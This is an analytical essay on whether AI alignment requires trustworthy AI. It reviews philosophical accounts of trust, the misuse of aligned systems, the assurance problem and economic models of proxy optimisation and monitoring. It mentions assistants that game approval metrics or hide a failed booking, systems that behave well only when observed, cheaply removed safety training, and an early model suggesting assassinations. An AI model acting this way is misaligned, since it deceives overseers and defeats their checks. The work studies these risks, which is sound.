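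Suppose a gas company uses an AI system to sort 1,000 customer messages, of which 40 report a possible leak and 960 are routine. The system labels 36 of the leak reports as routine and 14 of the routine messages as leaks. It has made 50 mistakes, so the company can truthfully call it 95 per cent reliable. An experienced call handler, who is right only 90 per cent of the time on both kinds of message, would mislabel about 4 leak reports and 96 routine messages. If a needless visit costs £100 and a missed leak costs £10,000 on average, the system's mistakes would cost £361,400 and the call handler's about £49,600.

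| | AI system | Call handler |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sorted correctly | 95% | 90% |
| Leaks missed, out of 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Needless visits | 14 | 96 |
| Total cost of mistakes | £361,400 | £49,600 |

The system with the better score costs the company about seven times as much. A program that labelled every message as routine would score even higher, at 96 per cent, but would miss every leak.

A different score would reveal the problem. One of the scores that Dorsch and Deroy recommend is F1, which combines precision P (the share of the system's leak warnings that are correct) with recall R (the share of real leaks that it catches):

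F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is 4 out of 18 and R is 4 out of 40, so F1 is about 0.14 out of a possible 1. But if the company counts routine messages as what it is trying to detect, the same results give an F1 of 0.97. The company can therefore use F1 to spot a problem with leaks only if it already knows that leaks are what matter.

F1 also describes average performance over a test set, whereas the screener in the child-welfare example needs to know about the case in front of her. Confidence figures for individual cases do not fully solve this. Suppose the gas company's system attaches "95 per cent confident" to every label, and 95 per cent of the labels are right, so the figure is calibrated. According to *Calibration resolves epistemic uncertainty* (2024), calibrated predictions are trustworthy only in the sense that someone acting on the prediction alone can do no better than treat it as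 the true probability. An employee who also reads the message and sees the words "smell of gas" can do much better.

The limits of calibration don't show that the company needs a trustworthy machine. It could measure leaks separately and have a person read every message that mentions a smell. But well-motivated AI could still have a role. A system that cared about customers' safety would be useful if it could tell when a message was unclear and passed it to a human because the stakes were high, but its concern wouldn't help if, like the system Nyrup worries about, it didn't know it was missing leaks.

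The role grows when a system handles open-ended requests. Developers can test a language model on standard sets of questions, but the results give only a rough idea of how it will do on a particular untested request. They could produce a specific score for one kind of medical diagnosis, for example, but not for everything people might ask.

### People who can answer for the system

If somebody has to choose the right score, users have to rely on that person's judgement. Inkeri Koskinen's *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (2024) examines this kind of dependence among scientists. Members of a research team often cannot check one another's work, and on the prevailing view they need trust, not just reliance, to accept it. That trust is possible only between agents who can be held accountable. Scientists depend on opaque AI tools in the same way, but the tools are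 not accountable to anyone, and no member of the team can fully vouch for what they do. Koskinen therefore agrees with Ryan that AI is not a candidate for trust, but her argument suggests that relying on an opaque tool may not be an adequate substitute.

In *AI and Trust* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier distinguishes interpersonal trust from social trust. Interpersonal trust rests on what someone knows of another person's character and intentions. Social trust lets strangers deal with one another because laws, reputations and security measures make good behaviour likely. For example, a passenger can get into a taxi without knowing the driver's character. Schneier fears that people will treat a chatty AI assistant as a friend when it is a service run by a company, and he wants government to make such services trustworthy.

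This suggests that a system can be safe to use when its surroundings are trustworthy, even if the system itself is not. *Trustworthy AI* criticises the European guidelines for conflating trust in a system with trust in its surroundings, which it calls nearly as doubtful as assuming that trusting a prison system is the same as trusting a prisoner. *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability* (Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, 2026) likewise attributes trustworthiness to a network that includes people, not to the artefact alone.

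The prison comparison is apt because a good prison does not depend on the prisoners' goodwill, though it does depend on the guards' ability to contain them. Much of social trust also works through the threat of punishment, which can influence a company but does not directly influence a machine. A fine gives the company a reason to build a safer system, but the company must also know how to build one.

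### Wider concepts of trust

Some philosophers reject the premise that only agents with feelings, commitments or a conscience can be trusted. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (Viehoff 2023) compares the usual accounts of trust with several that don't require these traits. On Philip Nickel's account, people trust a medical AI system when they give it discretion over something they value and expect it to serve its purpose, though they direct any blame at its designers. On C. Thi Nguyen's account, to trust something is to rely on it without questioning its reliability, as a climber can trust a rope or a walker the ground.

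Viehoff treats the choice between these concepts as a design problem. A good concept of trust should distinguish trust from reliance, help explain cooperation, make sense of feelings such as betrayal, and leave room for distrust. He finds that no concept is clearly best. The two kinds of account can also classify the same case differently. The people of Königsberg are said to have set their routines by Immanuel Kant's regular walks. On the usual accounts, they merely relied on him, because he owed them nothing, but on Nguyen's account they trusted him once they stopped wondering whether he would appear.

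Viehoff also points out that if only agents can be trusted, then only agents can be distrusted, and people lose a useful way of describing their wariness of machines. This matters for alignment because, on Nguyen's account, asking whether to trust an AI system means asking whether to stop checking it. People who delegate work to AI have to answer that question whether or not they think machines have feelings.

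Another approach gives AI systems obligations without treating them as moral agents. Simion and Kelp (2023) argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* that an AI system is trustworthy if it lives up to the obligations that come with its function. A cancer-detection system, for example, ought to detect cancer. Carter (2023) replies in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI* that the account works well for diagnostic systems but does not easily extend to systems whose function is not to represent how things are. The support assistant shows why the choice of function matters. If its function is whatever training rewarded, it lives up to that function when it discourages unhappy customers from answering the survey. The account correctly counts the assistant as untrustworthy if its function is what the company really wanted, but somebody still has to get the assistant to serve that function.

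### Does asking for trustworthiness restate the problem?

Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, tries to build the responsiveness that Pepijn Al finds missing. He first answers four kinds of sceptic:

- Some say that people merely rely on AI. Chen replies that this is less plausible now that people build so many of their plans around it, though he grants that vulnerability is not enough for trust, since nobody resents a tornado.
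- Some say that AI has no intentions. Chen replies that it has at least the aims it borrows from its designers, and that a system connected to the world by sensors might have rudimentary intentional states of its own.
- Some say that technology is neutral and only its users can be trusted. Chen replies that people make AI for purposes, so it is not neutral.
- Some say that distrust should be the default. Chen agrees where unjust regimes use AI as a tool, but not everywhere.

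Chen then borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that people often live up to trust because they want others to think well of them. He suggests building this desire for esteem into the reward that trains an AI system. For example, lenders, economists and government agencies could rate a credit-scoring system, with more weight given to well-regarded raters. The system would learn to act in ways that keep its ratings high.

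But a rating is a proxy, like the user approval that led Williams and colleagues' model to hide a failed booking. Chen acknowledges in a footnote that a system might exploit flaws in the reward, and calls this a general aspect of the value alignment problem that all AI researchers face. This is fair, but it means his way of making AI trustworthy works only if developers can already control the problem that trustworthy AI was supposed to solve.

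Others face the same difficulty as Chen. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) propose in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* that trust in an assistant is justified when the assistant is competent and aligned. If so, advising developers to solve alignment by building a trustworthy assistant is circular, because the assistant must be aligned before trust in it is justified.

The objection is strongest against trustworthiness as a method. If being trustworthy includes being aligned, the claim that alignment requires trustworthy AI is true by definition and therefore uninformative. On Carlsmith's definition, which leaves out motives, the claim is informative but might be false.

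Defenders of trustworthy AI can escape the circle by asking for less than full alignment. A new babysitter who doesn't know everything the parents want can still admit it, phone them when she is unsure, and do as they ask. An AI system with similar habits could help people work out their true objective before it had learned that objective itself. These habits give developers a definite target, much like the corrigibility condition in the plans to delegate alignment research. The case for trustworthy AI then depends on whether developers can instil and check these habits more easily than they can fully align a system.

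### If "trustworthy" means "reliably well-motivated"

Much of the dispute disappears if "trustworthy" means reliably well-motivated. Whatever steers a well-motivated system's choices leads it to do what the people it acts for would want, whether or not anyone is watching. A system could fit this description without feeling anything or deserving blame. Ryan's point that AI has no feelings and Dorsch and Deroy's point that it does not grasp norms as norms are then objections only to the word "trust". Pepijn Al's argument is also largely about the word, since a well-motivated system would behave well even if being trusted made no difference to it. The argument still supports a practical warning that telling a machine you trust it won't make it safer.

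Other objections still hold when "trustworthy" means "reliably well-motivated". Ryan is still right that manufacturers should answer for their products, because a well-motivated system can make mistakes and cannot compensate anyone. Koskinen's worry also remains, since an opaque system's good motives do not help a scientist explain or defend a result. Dorsch and Deroy's central claim holds for tasks with a known right answer and a well-chosen score, where the user gains little from learning about the system's motives. The restatement objection becomes stronger, because "reliably well-motivated" is very close to "aligned".

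### From screening tools to agents

Most of these arguments concern narrow systems, which do one kind of task. Ryan says so explicitly, partly because he regarded general AI as still speculative in 2020. Pepijn Al's abstract claims only that "narrow AI systems" cannot respond to trust. Chen's worked example is credit scoring, and Simion and Kelp's account works best for diagnosis. AI agents in 2026 do a much wider range of work, often in many steps, and can read what people tell them about a task's purpose.

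Ryan's claim about feelings may well hold for these agents, since being able to do more tasks is not evidence of feeling anything. The claim about responsiveness is harder to apply to them, because an agent can at least detect that someone is counting on it and adjust what it does.

Dorsch and Deroy's argument changes most. An agent that runs a support desk or a research project will meet requests for which nobody has a ground truth or a record of performance. On their account, trust fills this kind of gap between people, as in the haircut example. Dorsch and Deroy anticipate the point in a footnote and reply that deploying AI in novel situations, without the training they require, would violate ethical codes and be bad engineering. This position is coherent, but it rules out much of what people now use general-purpose agents for. Those who use them anyway need another reason to expect good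 behaviour in unfamiliar cases. They might get it from testing a broad sample of requirements, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose, from limiting the damage an agent can do, or from evidence about its motives.

The distinction between reliability and good motives is also less sharp for agents. Dorsch and Deroy define a reliable agent as one that would succeed in relevant situations that have not yet arisen. For a system that can recognise a test, one such situation is when it believes nobody is checking. A system that behaved well only under observation would not meet their definition, even if it scored highly on tests. To establish that an agent is reliable, people would have to find out what it does when it thinks it is unobserved, which is much of what they wanted to learn by asking about its motives.

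## Whether a trustworthy system would be enough

Even if developers build an AI agent that is well-motivated towards the people it acts for, and so behaves well whether or not anyone is watching, the alignment problem could remain. Those people might have bad aims or disagree with one another. The agent might make a serious mistake despite its good motives. It might also deserve trust, but people might be unable to tell it from a good imitation. None of this counts against the claim that alignment requires trustworthy AI, because trustworthy AI could be necessary without being enough.

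### A loyal system with a bad master

A secret police chief might ask an AI system to search phone records for people likely to join a protest, and a system loyal to him would do this well. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls this the "bad principal problem". Aligning a system more closely with a principal who wants to misuse it does harm, because the system becomes more useful to him. Closer alignment also removes a reason for caution, since the police chief might hesitate to use a system prone to catastrophic accidents.

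Misuse by customers is different, because a chatbot company doesn't want its users to learn how to make biological weapons. A chatbot better aligned with the company will refuse more such requests, but aligning it with users could have the opposite effect. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible to users, and only later to be harmless. When a tester of the early version posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI down, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them.

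*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) develops the problem into a possible dilemma about AGI, defined as AI superior to humans in virtually all cognitive capacities. If an AGI's goals differ from its designers', it may try to take control, because power helps with almost any goal. If it shares their goals, they could use it to take control themselves. Deliberate misuse on that scale seems to require an aligned system, because nobody can carry out a long plan with a system pursuing other goals.

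The philosopher Simon Friederich has argued that the danger of misuse follows from the meaning of "aligned", since a completely aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the danger depends on whose goals the system follows. If it follows the goals of one group, people outside that group have no protection, but the group could include everyone whose interests matter morally. Alignment also comes in degrees, and a system may match people's goals at one moment without following them as they change. Such a system is harder to misuse over a long period but more likely to drift out of alignment. So there is no strict dilemma between misalignment and misuse, and the size of the tradeoff depends on what alignment techniques do in practice.

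Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that some influential alignment techniques make catastrophic misuse more likely. Training on human ratings makes a model more helpful and honest, which would also make it more useful to someone planning a poisoning. Developers train models to be harmless to counter this, but a small amount of further training can undo that harmlessness. Guest and colleagues reported in 2023 that anyone with a language model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) could largely remove its safety features for hundreds of dollars. A company's own engineers, or a government that coerces them, could also use alignment techniques to give an aligned system new goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examined only a few techniques and describe the matter as "necessarily speculative".

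Defenders of trustworthy AI can reply that a trustworthy agent would refuse to help the police chief. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that a superhuman agent with the goal of resisting misuse would probably succeed most of the time. But the plans to delegate alignment research require corrigibility, and a system that lets people correct it may also let a new owner redirect it. If the system decides for itself which orders to obey, it may refuse a correction that it ought to accept. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) describes alignment as "robust reasonable compliance", not as loving humanity. The difficulty is defining "reasonable" to exclude the police chief's order but include legitimate orders that the system would rather not follow.

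Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung put more hope in social measures that reduce the risks of both takeover and misuse, such as slowing the race between developers, requiring independent risk assessments and making companies liable for harm. Most of these measures would be worth having even if the system were perfectly trustworthy.

### Principals who disagree

According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, on 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the AI company Anthropic a national security threat to the supply chain and banned it from government contracts. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its product for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. Even a perfectly trustworthy model would have had to follow either its developer or its customer on these uses, and good will towards both would not have settled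 which had the right to decide.

LaCroix has a framework for separating this kind of failure from others. He describes misalignment as varying along three axes:

- **Objectives**: how well the system's formal objective captures what its principals really want.
- **Information**: how well people can observe, understand and verify what the system does.
- **Principals**: whose interests count, and how far those interests conflict.

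Progress on one axis doesn't guarantee progress on the others. A predictive policing system could forecast crime perfectly and be open to inspection, yet still serve the police at the expense of the neighbourhoods they patrol. LaCroix calls the people who build, sell, regulate or use a system its "shareholders", and those it affects its "stakeholders". He expects the worst misalignment where the two groups are distinct.

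Improving one axis can even make another worse. If developers consult more groups, they may find it harder to write down a single objective. If they use more data and more complicated training to capture that objective, they may produce a system that nobody can inspect. LaCroix also proposes the scaling hypothesis that alignment gets harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people. He offers it as a claim about how the axes interact, not as a theorem.

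He also does not think developers can avoid the conflict by aligning AI with "human values". The values everyone shares are either too few or too abstract to guide a machine. Everyone may favour fairness, for example, but disagree about who should get a hospital bed. The usual way of training on human ratings averages people's preferences, which hides their disagreements.

LaCroix concludes that alignment is a problem of governance as well as engineering. Regulators and liability law can limit the objectives companies pursue. Audits and incident reports can spread information, while public consultation and democratic oversight can widen the set of people whose interests count. Some philosophers suggest that people who disagree about values could still agree on a fair procedure for choosing them. LaCroix accepts that this would help with conflicts between principals, but it would not fix a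 bad proxy or make an opaque system easier to inspect.

A trustworthy system would still reduce misalignment along the objectives and information axes, because it could ask what a badly written objective was meant to achieve and report honestly on its own work. The principals axis is harder, because a system that chose between the parties would be taking over a decision that many people think belongs to them.

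### A helper that means well

Suppose an assistant buys apples because it believes its employer likes them, but the employer prefers oranges. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Paul Christiano (2018) counts this assistant as aligned because it was trying to do what the employer wanted. His definition covers motives but not knowledge or ability, so an aligned assistant can still misunderstand instructions or overlook side effects.

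Christiano also lists a more serious mistake, that an aligned AI might build an unaligned one while trying to build an aligned one. Carlsmith hopes that AI agents will help design the next generation of AI, but if an agent made this mistake, people could lose control even though the agent never wanted power.

More capable systems may make such mistakes less often, but they can also carry out bad plans more effectively, and they make many more decisions. A clerk who makes ten decisions a day and gets one in 10,000 disastrously wrong will cause a disaster about once every four years. An AI system with the same error rate that makes a million decisions a day will cause about 100 disasters a day.

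Trustworthiness includes competence, so a system that makes 100 disastrous decisions a day at a job is not trustworthy for that job. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) separates competence trust from alignment trust, which concerns the motives of an assistant or its developers. A system that must deserve both is harder to build, and it can still make errors, just as a trustworthy surgeon sometimes loses a patient. Where a single error would be irreversible, people would want other safeguards even if the system were competent and well-meaning.

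### Good behaviour in an unfamiliar mind

A company might have two support assistants that have been honest in every test, but only one that would stay honest if the company stopped checking. If the company can't tell which one that is, it has to check both, so having a trustworthy assistant doesn't reduce the amount of checking it has to do.

People face the same problem with new employees, but they have more evidence. Most people find it hard to lie without showing some sign of it, and humans may have evolved to notice those signs. An AI system has no particular reason to show them. People are also good at guessing what one human ability implies about others. Someone who passes the bar exam probably knows a good deal of law that was not on the exam, whereas an AI system's pass is weaker evidence of wider competence. For example, an image classifier can seem to understand a concept but label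 a picture completely wrongly after a change too small for a person to see, because it was using different features of the image from those a person would use.

Training makes the inference weaker still. Developers train language models to imitate human writing and to produce answers that people like, so a model may seem candid and considerate whatever its motives are. Bayes' rule shows why this matters:

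odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | trustworthy) / P(evidence | imitation)

Suppose that half of all job applicants are honest, and that 90 per cent of honest applicants and 30 per cent of dishonest ones seem candid at interview. Honest applicants are then three times as likely to seem candid, so an applicant who seems candid has a 75 per cent chance of being honest. If training makes 99 per cent of both trustworthy systems and imitations seem candid, an interview provides no evidence about which kind a system is.

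Behaviour can still be useful evidence. A test is informative whenever a system that imitates trustworthiness is more likely to fail it than a trustworthy one, though that difference can shrink if systems recognise that they are being tested. The odd mistakes of image classifiers may come more from how they process images than from alien concepts, and better engineering might fix that. Researchers can also inspect the computations behind a model's answer, which they can't do with a job applicant, although they still struggle to understand what they find.

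*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* calls this the assurance problem and suggests that it may be much harder than alignment itself. The post says that when companies call a model aligned, they mean that it seems aligned to them. In Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the central difficulty is that nobody can test the most important case both directly and safely. People who rely on an AI's motives to prevent a loss of control are relying on it to reject real opportunities to take over, and to test this directly they would have to give it one.

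Guest and colleagues warn that false assurance can also cause harm, because people who overestimate a system's alignment may drop other precautions. They describe a "dangerous valley" that can occur even when the developer understands the risks. A very badly aligned system may be too dangerous for a company to want to deploy. A somewhat better one may be safe enough that the company, which collects the profits, finds the risk worth taking, even though it isn't worth it for everyone else who bears the risk.

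### Is a duty of loyalty sufficient?

*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, by Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman, seems to point the other way with its claim that fiduciary AI is sufficient for alignment. To build such a system, or audit one, they propose six steps. An AI that manages a family trust for two sisters shows how the steps work:

1. **Context.** The designer works out the purpose, roles and rules of the setting, which here come largely from trust law.
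2. **Identification.** The designer decides who the principals are. They are the sisters, not the bank that runs the system.
3. **Assessment.** The designer finds out what is in each sister's interests from her choices, her stated preferences or measures of well-being. The law may also supply a standard, such as the prudent investor rule, which tells trustees to seek good returns for the risk they take.
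4. **Aggregation.** One sister may want income now and the other growth. A duty of impartiality allows the system to treat them differently, but not out of favouritism or self-interest.
5. **Loyalty.** The system serves the interests that emerge from the earlier steps and follows more specific duties, such as disclosing conflicts of interest.
6. **Care.** The designer guards against foreseeable accidents, including reward hacking and changes in the conditions under which the system works.

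Benthall and Shekman prefer a model of loyalty in which the fiduciary uses its discretion to serve the principal's best interests rather than only obeying instructions, because instructions to a complex system are always incomplete. For example, an email service might keep deleted messages for a while in case a user deleted one by mistake.

Benthall and Shekman's claim that a fiduciary system would be sufficient for alignment is modest, because they treat loyalty as alignment with the principals' assessed best interests. A system that fully lives up to the duty is therefore aligned with those interests more or less by definition. Meeting the duty isn't necessary for alignment, since an aligned system might act far outside any narrow role, whereas a fiduciary system stays within one and may, for instance, collect only the data it needs. For legal compliance, however, they say that using the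 six steps will be "necessary at best, and never sufficient".

The fiduciary standard addresses several of the problems because it requires more than good motives. A duty of care covers some honest mistakes, legal rules restrict what a bad principal can demand, and courts can review a fiduciary's conduct afterwards. But a court can't undo a permanent loss of control, and a dictator can change the law. Combining many people's preferences is also difficult in principle. Benthall and Shekman cite a theorem about elections in which voters rank the options and one option wins. It shows that every such voting rule lets one person dictate the result, allows only two possible outcomes, or sometimes rewards people for voting insincerely.

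Assessment raises the proxy problem again. Benthall and Shekman imagine a social media company that treats the time people spend on its service as a measure of their interests, until the service turns out to be addictive. A court could find the company negligent even if it acted in good faith. They also accept that an AI corporate director would be particularly risky, because it might have sweeping powers and a narrow duty to protect shareholders' investments. Such a director could endanger other people while remaining loyal to its principals.

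### Are these failures of alignment?

Someone who accepts Christiano's definition can reply that none of these cases is a failure of alignment. The police chief's system is aligned with a bad man, which is a political problem. The assistant that bought apples lacked knowledge. A trustworthy system that nobody can identify as trustworthy is already aligned, and people just can't be sure that it is. On this view, a system that reliably tries to do what its operator wants is aligned, so that kind of trustworthiness is enough to solve the alignment problem.

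The reply depends heavily on the definition of alignment. Guest and colleagues call definitions like Christiano's minimal because those definitions compare a system with a particular actor's wishes. On maximal definitions, an aligned system does what is morally good, so the police chief's system is misaligned. On hazard-focused definitions, an aligned system avoids certain dangers, so whether the chief's system is aligned depends on whether those dangers include political repression.

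Even under a minimal definition of alignment, developers can't train a system to follow "the principal" without deciding, at least in practice, whose wishes prevail when people disagree. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* warns that competition may decide this, leaving AI aligned with companies that care about profit more than people. The post also distinguishes a tool that behaves as intended from an agent that acts on its principal's values. A translation app only has to translate when asked, but an agent that guesses what people would want next and does it needs a much fuller grasp of their values, so it matters more whose values it has.

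The reply about competence works only if alignment means that an AI tries to do what people intend. If it means that the AI does what they intend, the assistant that bought apples failed, though not badly. Christiano accepts that a broader definition would be defensible, but he prefers the narrow one because he thinks the problems it leaves out are less urgent and probably need different techniques.

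Assurance is harder to set aside, because developers could build an aligned system without solving the alignment problem. They might produce a trustworthy system by luck and not know whether the same method would work again. If they were too uncertain to use it for anything important, they would have handled the problem in Carlsmith's sense without solving it. If they used it anyway, they might get its benefits, but they would be gambling that it was trustworthy.

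## What economic models of delegation and proxies show

Economists who study delegation usually assume that the agent pursues its own interests, and ask how well the principal can do anyway. Their models therefore help test the claim that alignment requires trustworthy AI. If a principal can get good results from an agent that is selfish or has the wrong goal, at least some delegation doesn't depend on trust.

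### A goal with something missing

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell imagine a human who can change the world only through a robot. The human cares about L attributes of the world and always wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The human gives the robot a proxy that covers only J of the L attributes. The robot keeps raising the proxy, with no aim of harming the human.

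Suppose the company with the support assistant values four things: quick replies, a friendly tone, problems that stay solved, and honest advice about refunds. The assistant has 4 units of effort to divide among them. If s₁ to s₄ are the amounts it spends on each, the company's true utility is

U = ln s₁ + ln s₂ + ln s₃ + ln s₄

With logarithms, each extra unit is worth less than the one before, and having almost none of any one thing is disastrous. The company can measure only speed and tone, so its proxy is ln s₁ + ln s₂.

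| Speed, tone, solutions, honesty | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.81 | −0.58 |
| 1.9, 1.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.28 | −3.32 |

The proxy rises at every step while the company gets worse off. The assistant has only 4 units to allocate, so the proxy can never exceed 1.39, but true utility can fall without limit. The last gains in the proxy are tiny and come with very large losses in true utility. If the assistant left only 0.001 units each for solutions and honesty, true utility would be about −12.4.

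Optimising a proxy can raise true utility at first. In the company's case, the assistant starts from an even split, which is the best the company can do, so every move away from it is a loss. If the assistant had started at (0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5), the same proxy would first have led it towards the even split, and true utility would have risen from −0.58 to 0 before falling again. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system whose designers value advertising revenue, good engagement, varied content and the well-being of the community. Whichever two of these the designers put in the proxy, overall utility ends up lower than it was at the start.

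Two theorems explain the pattern. They assume that true utility rises continuously with every attribute, that the proxy does the same with the attributes it covers, and that more of any attribute always uses more resources. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its floor. Otherwise the robot could cut an omitted attribute a little and use the freed resources to increase one the proxy covers.

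The second theorem covers how bad this can get. It concerns the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

which contains the states that resources allow (C is the resource constraint) and that give the human utility of at least u. Suppose this set is compact for every u. Roughly, this means that if you go far enough in any direction, the world becomes either unaffordable or worse than u. Then for any u, however low, and any omitted attribute, there is a number B such that if the attribute's floor is below B, optimising the proxy eventually leaves the human with utility of u or less. The converse also holds, so compactness is exactly the condition for this guarantee. The support desk meets it, because no attribute can exceed 4 units and utility plunges as any of them approaches zero.

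The theorems strongly support the first step of the case for trustworthy AI, since leaving something out of a goal can be ruinous even when the robot hides nothing. They support the last step less strongly, because some of the remedies don't involve a loyal robot.

### Changing the goal along the way

One remedy is to build a robot that doesn't change the attributes the proxy omits, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But it is hard to keep a robot from affecting things that nobody has listed.

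The other remedy is for the human to check the state of the world at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. If effort on speed, tone, solutions and honesty stands at (0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5), the company should reward speed and tone, which are in short supply, and stop once effort is evenly split. If it checks late and finds (1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5), it should reward solutions and honesty instead. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy made of the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources leads to real improvement, as long as the world stays near its current state.

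Their proof requires the robot to be efficient, meaning that it may sacrifice honesty for faster replies but not for nothing. A wasteful robot could destroy an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the proxy. Against the worst such robot, the human's safest policy is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing. The proof also requires that the robot change the world slowly compared with how often the human checks, and that it not stop the human from changing the proxy.

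A robot could meet all these conditions without caring about anybody, so the result counts against the claim that only a loyal agent can close the gap. However, letting people change the proxy is a form of corrigibility, which the plans to delegate alignment research list among the conditions for justified trust. By that undemanding standard of trustworthiness, the remedy does need a trustworthy agent. The human also has to see the true state of the world, and an assistant rewarded for speed may learn to make everything else look fine even when it isn't.

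### When does optimising a proxy do harm?

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is too weak a condition for predicting harm, because it guarantees harm only if the floors are low enough. Suppose consumer law keeps solutions and honesty from falling below 0.5 units each, and the assistant starts at (0.2, 0.2, 1.8, 1.8), where true utility is −2.04. Maximising speed and tone moves it to (1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5) and raises true utility to −0.58, which is worse than an even split but much better than the starting point. A floor of this kind limits the damage whatever the assistant's motives are.

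Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value. If the worst that can happen to the company is bankruptcy, the second theorem doesn't apply, yet optimizing the proxy could still bankrupt the company.

Neth proposes two conditions instead. Under Minimal Balance, every best feasible state has at least one omitted attribute above its floor. Maximising the proxy drives every omitted attribute to its floor, so it can't reach a best state. Under Actual Balance, some omitted attribute starts above its floor, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting point. Maximising the proxy then eventually leads to a worse state than doing nothing.

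In the support desk example, with floors of 0.5 and an even split at the start, the company's highest possible utility with honesty at its floor is −0.23. This is below its starting utility of 0, so Actual Balance holds. It fails if the company starts at −2.04, because almost any rearrangement would be an improvement. Whether a proxy is dangerous therefore depends partly on how much people already have to lose. These results concern only the long run, and Neth points out that they don't show how soon the harm occurs.

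Neth also doubts that people can keep updating the proxy as the remedy requires. They would have to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters, and if they could do that, they would have little need for a proxy. He suggests a more modest policy, "chill optimization", in which people pursue the best available proxy, stop when things seem to be getting worse, and try to find a better one. They then need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. Even this can be difficult if the harm comes late or has several causes, and the policy won't work on an AI system that resists being switched off.

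*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) points out that training doesn't reliably produce a system that meets its stated objective. The model may be unable to represent the best solution, its training data are only a sample of the world, and training stops before it finds the best available version. Even a perfect objective would leave some gap between what developers asked for and what they got.

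Whether more optimisation widens this gap depends on how large the rare errors are. Suppose the company scores 1,000 versions of its assistant. For 999 of them, the score is close to their true quality, which lies between 0 and 10, but one bad version exploits a flaw in the scoring to gain an extra 100 points. If the company picks at random from the 100 highest scorers, it has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding the bad version. Selecting harder, by taking only the highest scorer, guarantees that it picks the bad version.

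Maier and colleagues draw on mathematical results about when optimising a proxy helps. The results depend on the error, which is the difference between the proxy and the true goal. If extreme errors are rare compared with extreme values of the goal, more optimisation keeps helping. As extreme errors become relatively more common, it stops helping and can then do harm. Because nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can work out in advance which case applies or at what point more optimisation stops helping. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need to limit optimisation, perhaps by stopping training early or restricting what a model can represent.

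The argument supports caution better than it supports any particular limit. The mathematical results cover particular families of probability distributions, and Maier and colleagues infer that the harmful case is likely because a proxy can go wrong in many ways. Without a way to find the breaking point, nobody can be sure that a given limit falls short of it.

### How much checking can replace trust?

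The proxy models leave out hidden conduct, which economists study as moral hazard. The simplest model compares what an agent gains by cheating with what it expects to lose. A self-interested agent will comply if

p × F ≥ g

where p is the chance of detection, F is the penalty and g is the gain from cheating. If the gain is 10 and the penalty is 100, a 10 per cent chance of detection is enough. If the penalty is only 20, it takes 50 per cent.

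The same inequality can show what trustworthiness would add. If the agent is reluctant to cheat, and that reluctance is equivalent to a loss of 4 whether or not it gets caught, the principal needs fewer checks.

| Penalty, for a gain of 10 | Detection needed, selfish agent | Detection needed, reluctant agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 6% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 10 | 100% | 60% |
| 5 | no rate is enough | no rate is enough |

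Monitoring can replace trust completely in the first two rows. In the third, the principal has to catch a selfish agent every time, which is rarely possible, so a little reluctance to cheat becomes very useful. In the last row, neither checking nor this much reluctance is enough, and the principal needs an agent with stronger scruples or a way to prevent cheating altogether.

Repeated checks can make up for a weak test. In an example in *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026), the principal has a 40 per cent chance of restricting a misbehaving agent after one audit signal and a 92 per cent chance after five independent signals, although the agent may discount a penalty that arrives later. The improvement depends on the signals being independent. Repeating a check doesn't help catch a kind of cheating that the monitor can't recognise.

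Checking also gets harder as the volume of work grows. A company that must check 10 per cent of an assistant's replies has to check 100 a day if the assistant sends 1,000, but 100,000 if it sends a million. Human checking doesn't get cheaper as quickly as AI work does. The company could use another AI system as the checker, but that system would need a reason to check properly.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model both sides of this arrangement. Their starting point is the economist Gary Becker's 1968 theory that people decide whether to commit crimes by weighing the gain against the chance and severity of punishment. They add an auditor that earns c for catching misconduct, pays a for each audit, and loses f for each false alarm. The only balance point, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, is

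compliance rate = (c − a) / (c + f)

audit rate = g / F

The penalty F doesn't appear in the first formula, so if c is 10, a is 1 and f is 2, the agent complies 75 per cent of the time whether F is 20 or 100. The heavier penalty only cuts the audit rate from 50 to 10 per cent, because an auditor that expects good behaviour has less reason to look. To get 99 per cent compliance, the company would have to raise c, the auditor's reward for a catch, from 10 to 298.

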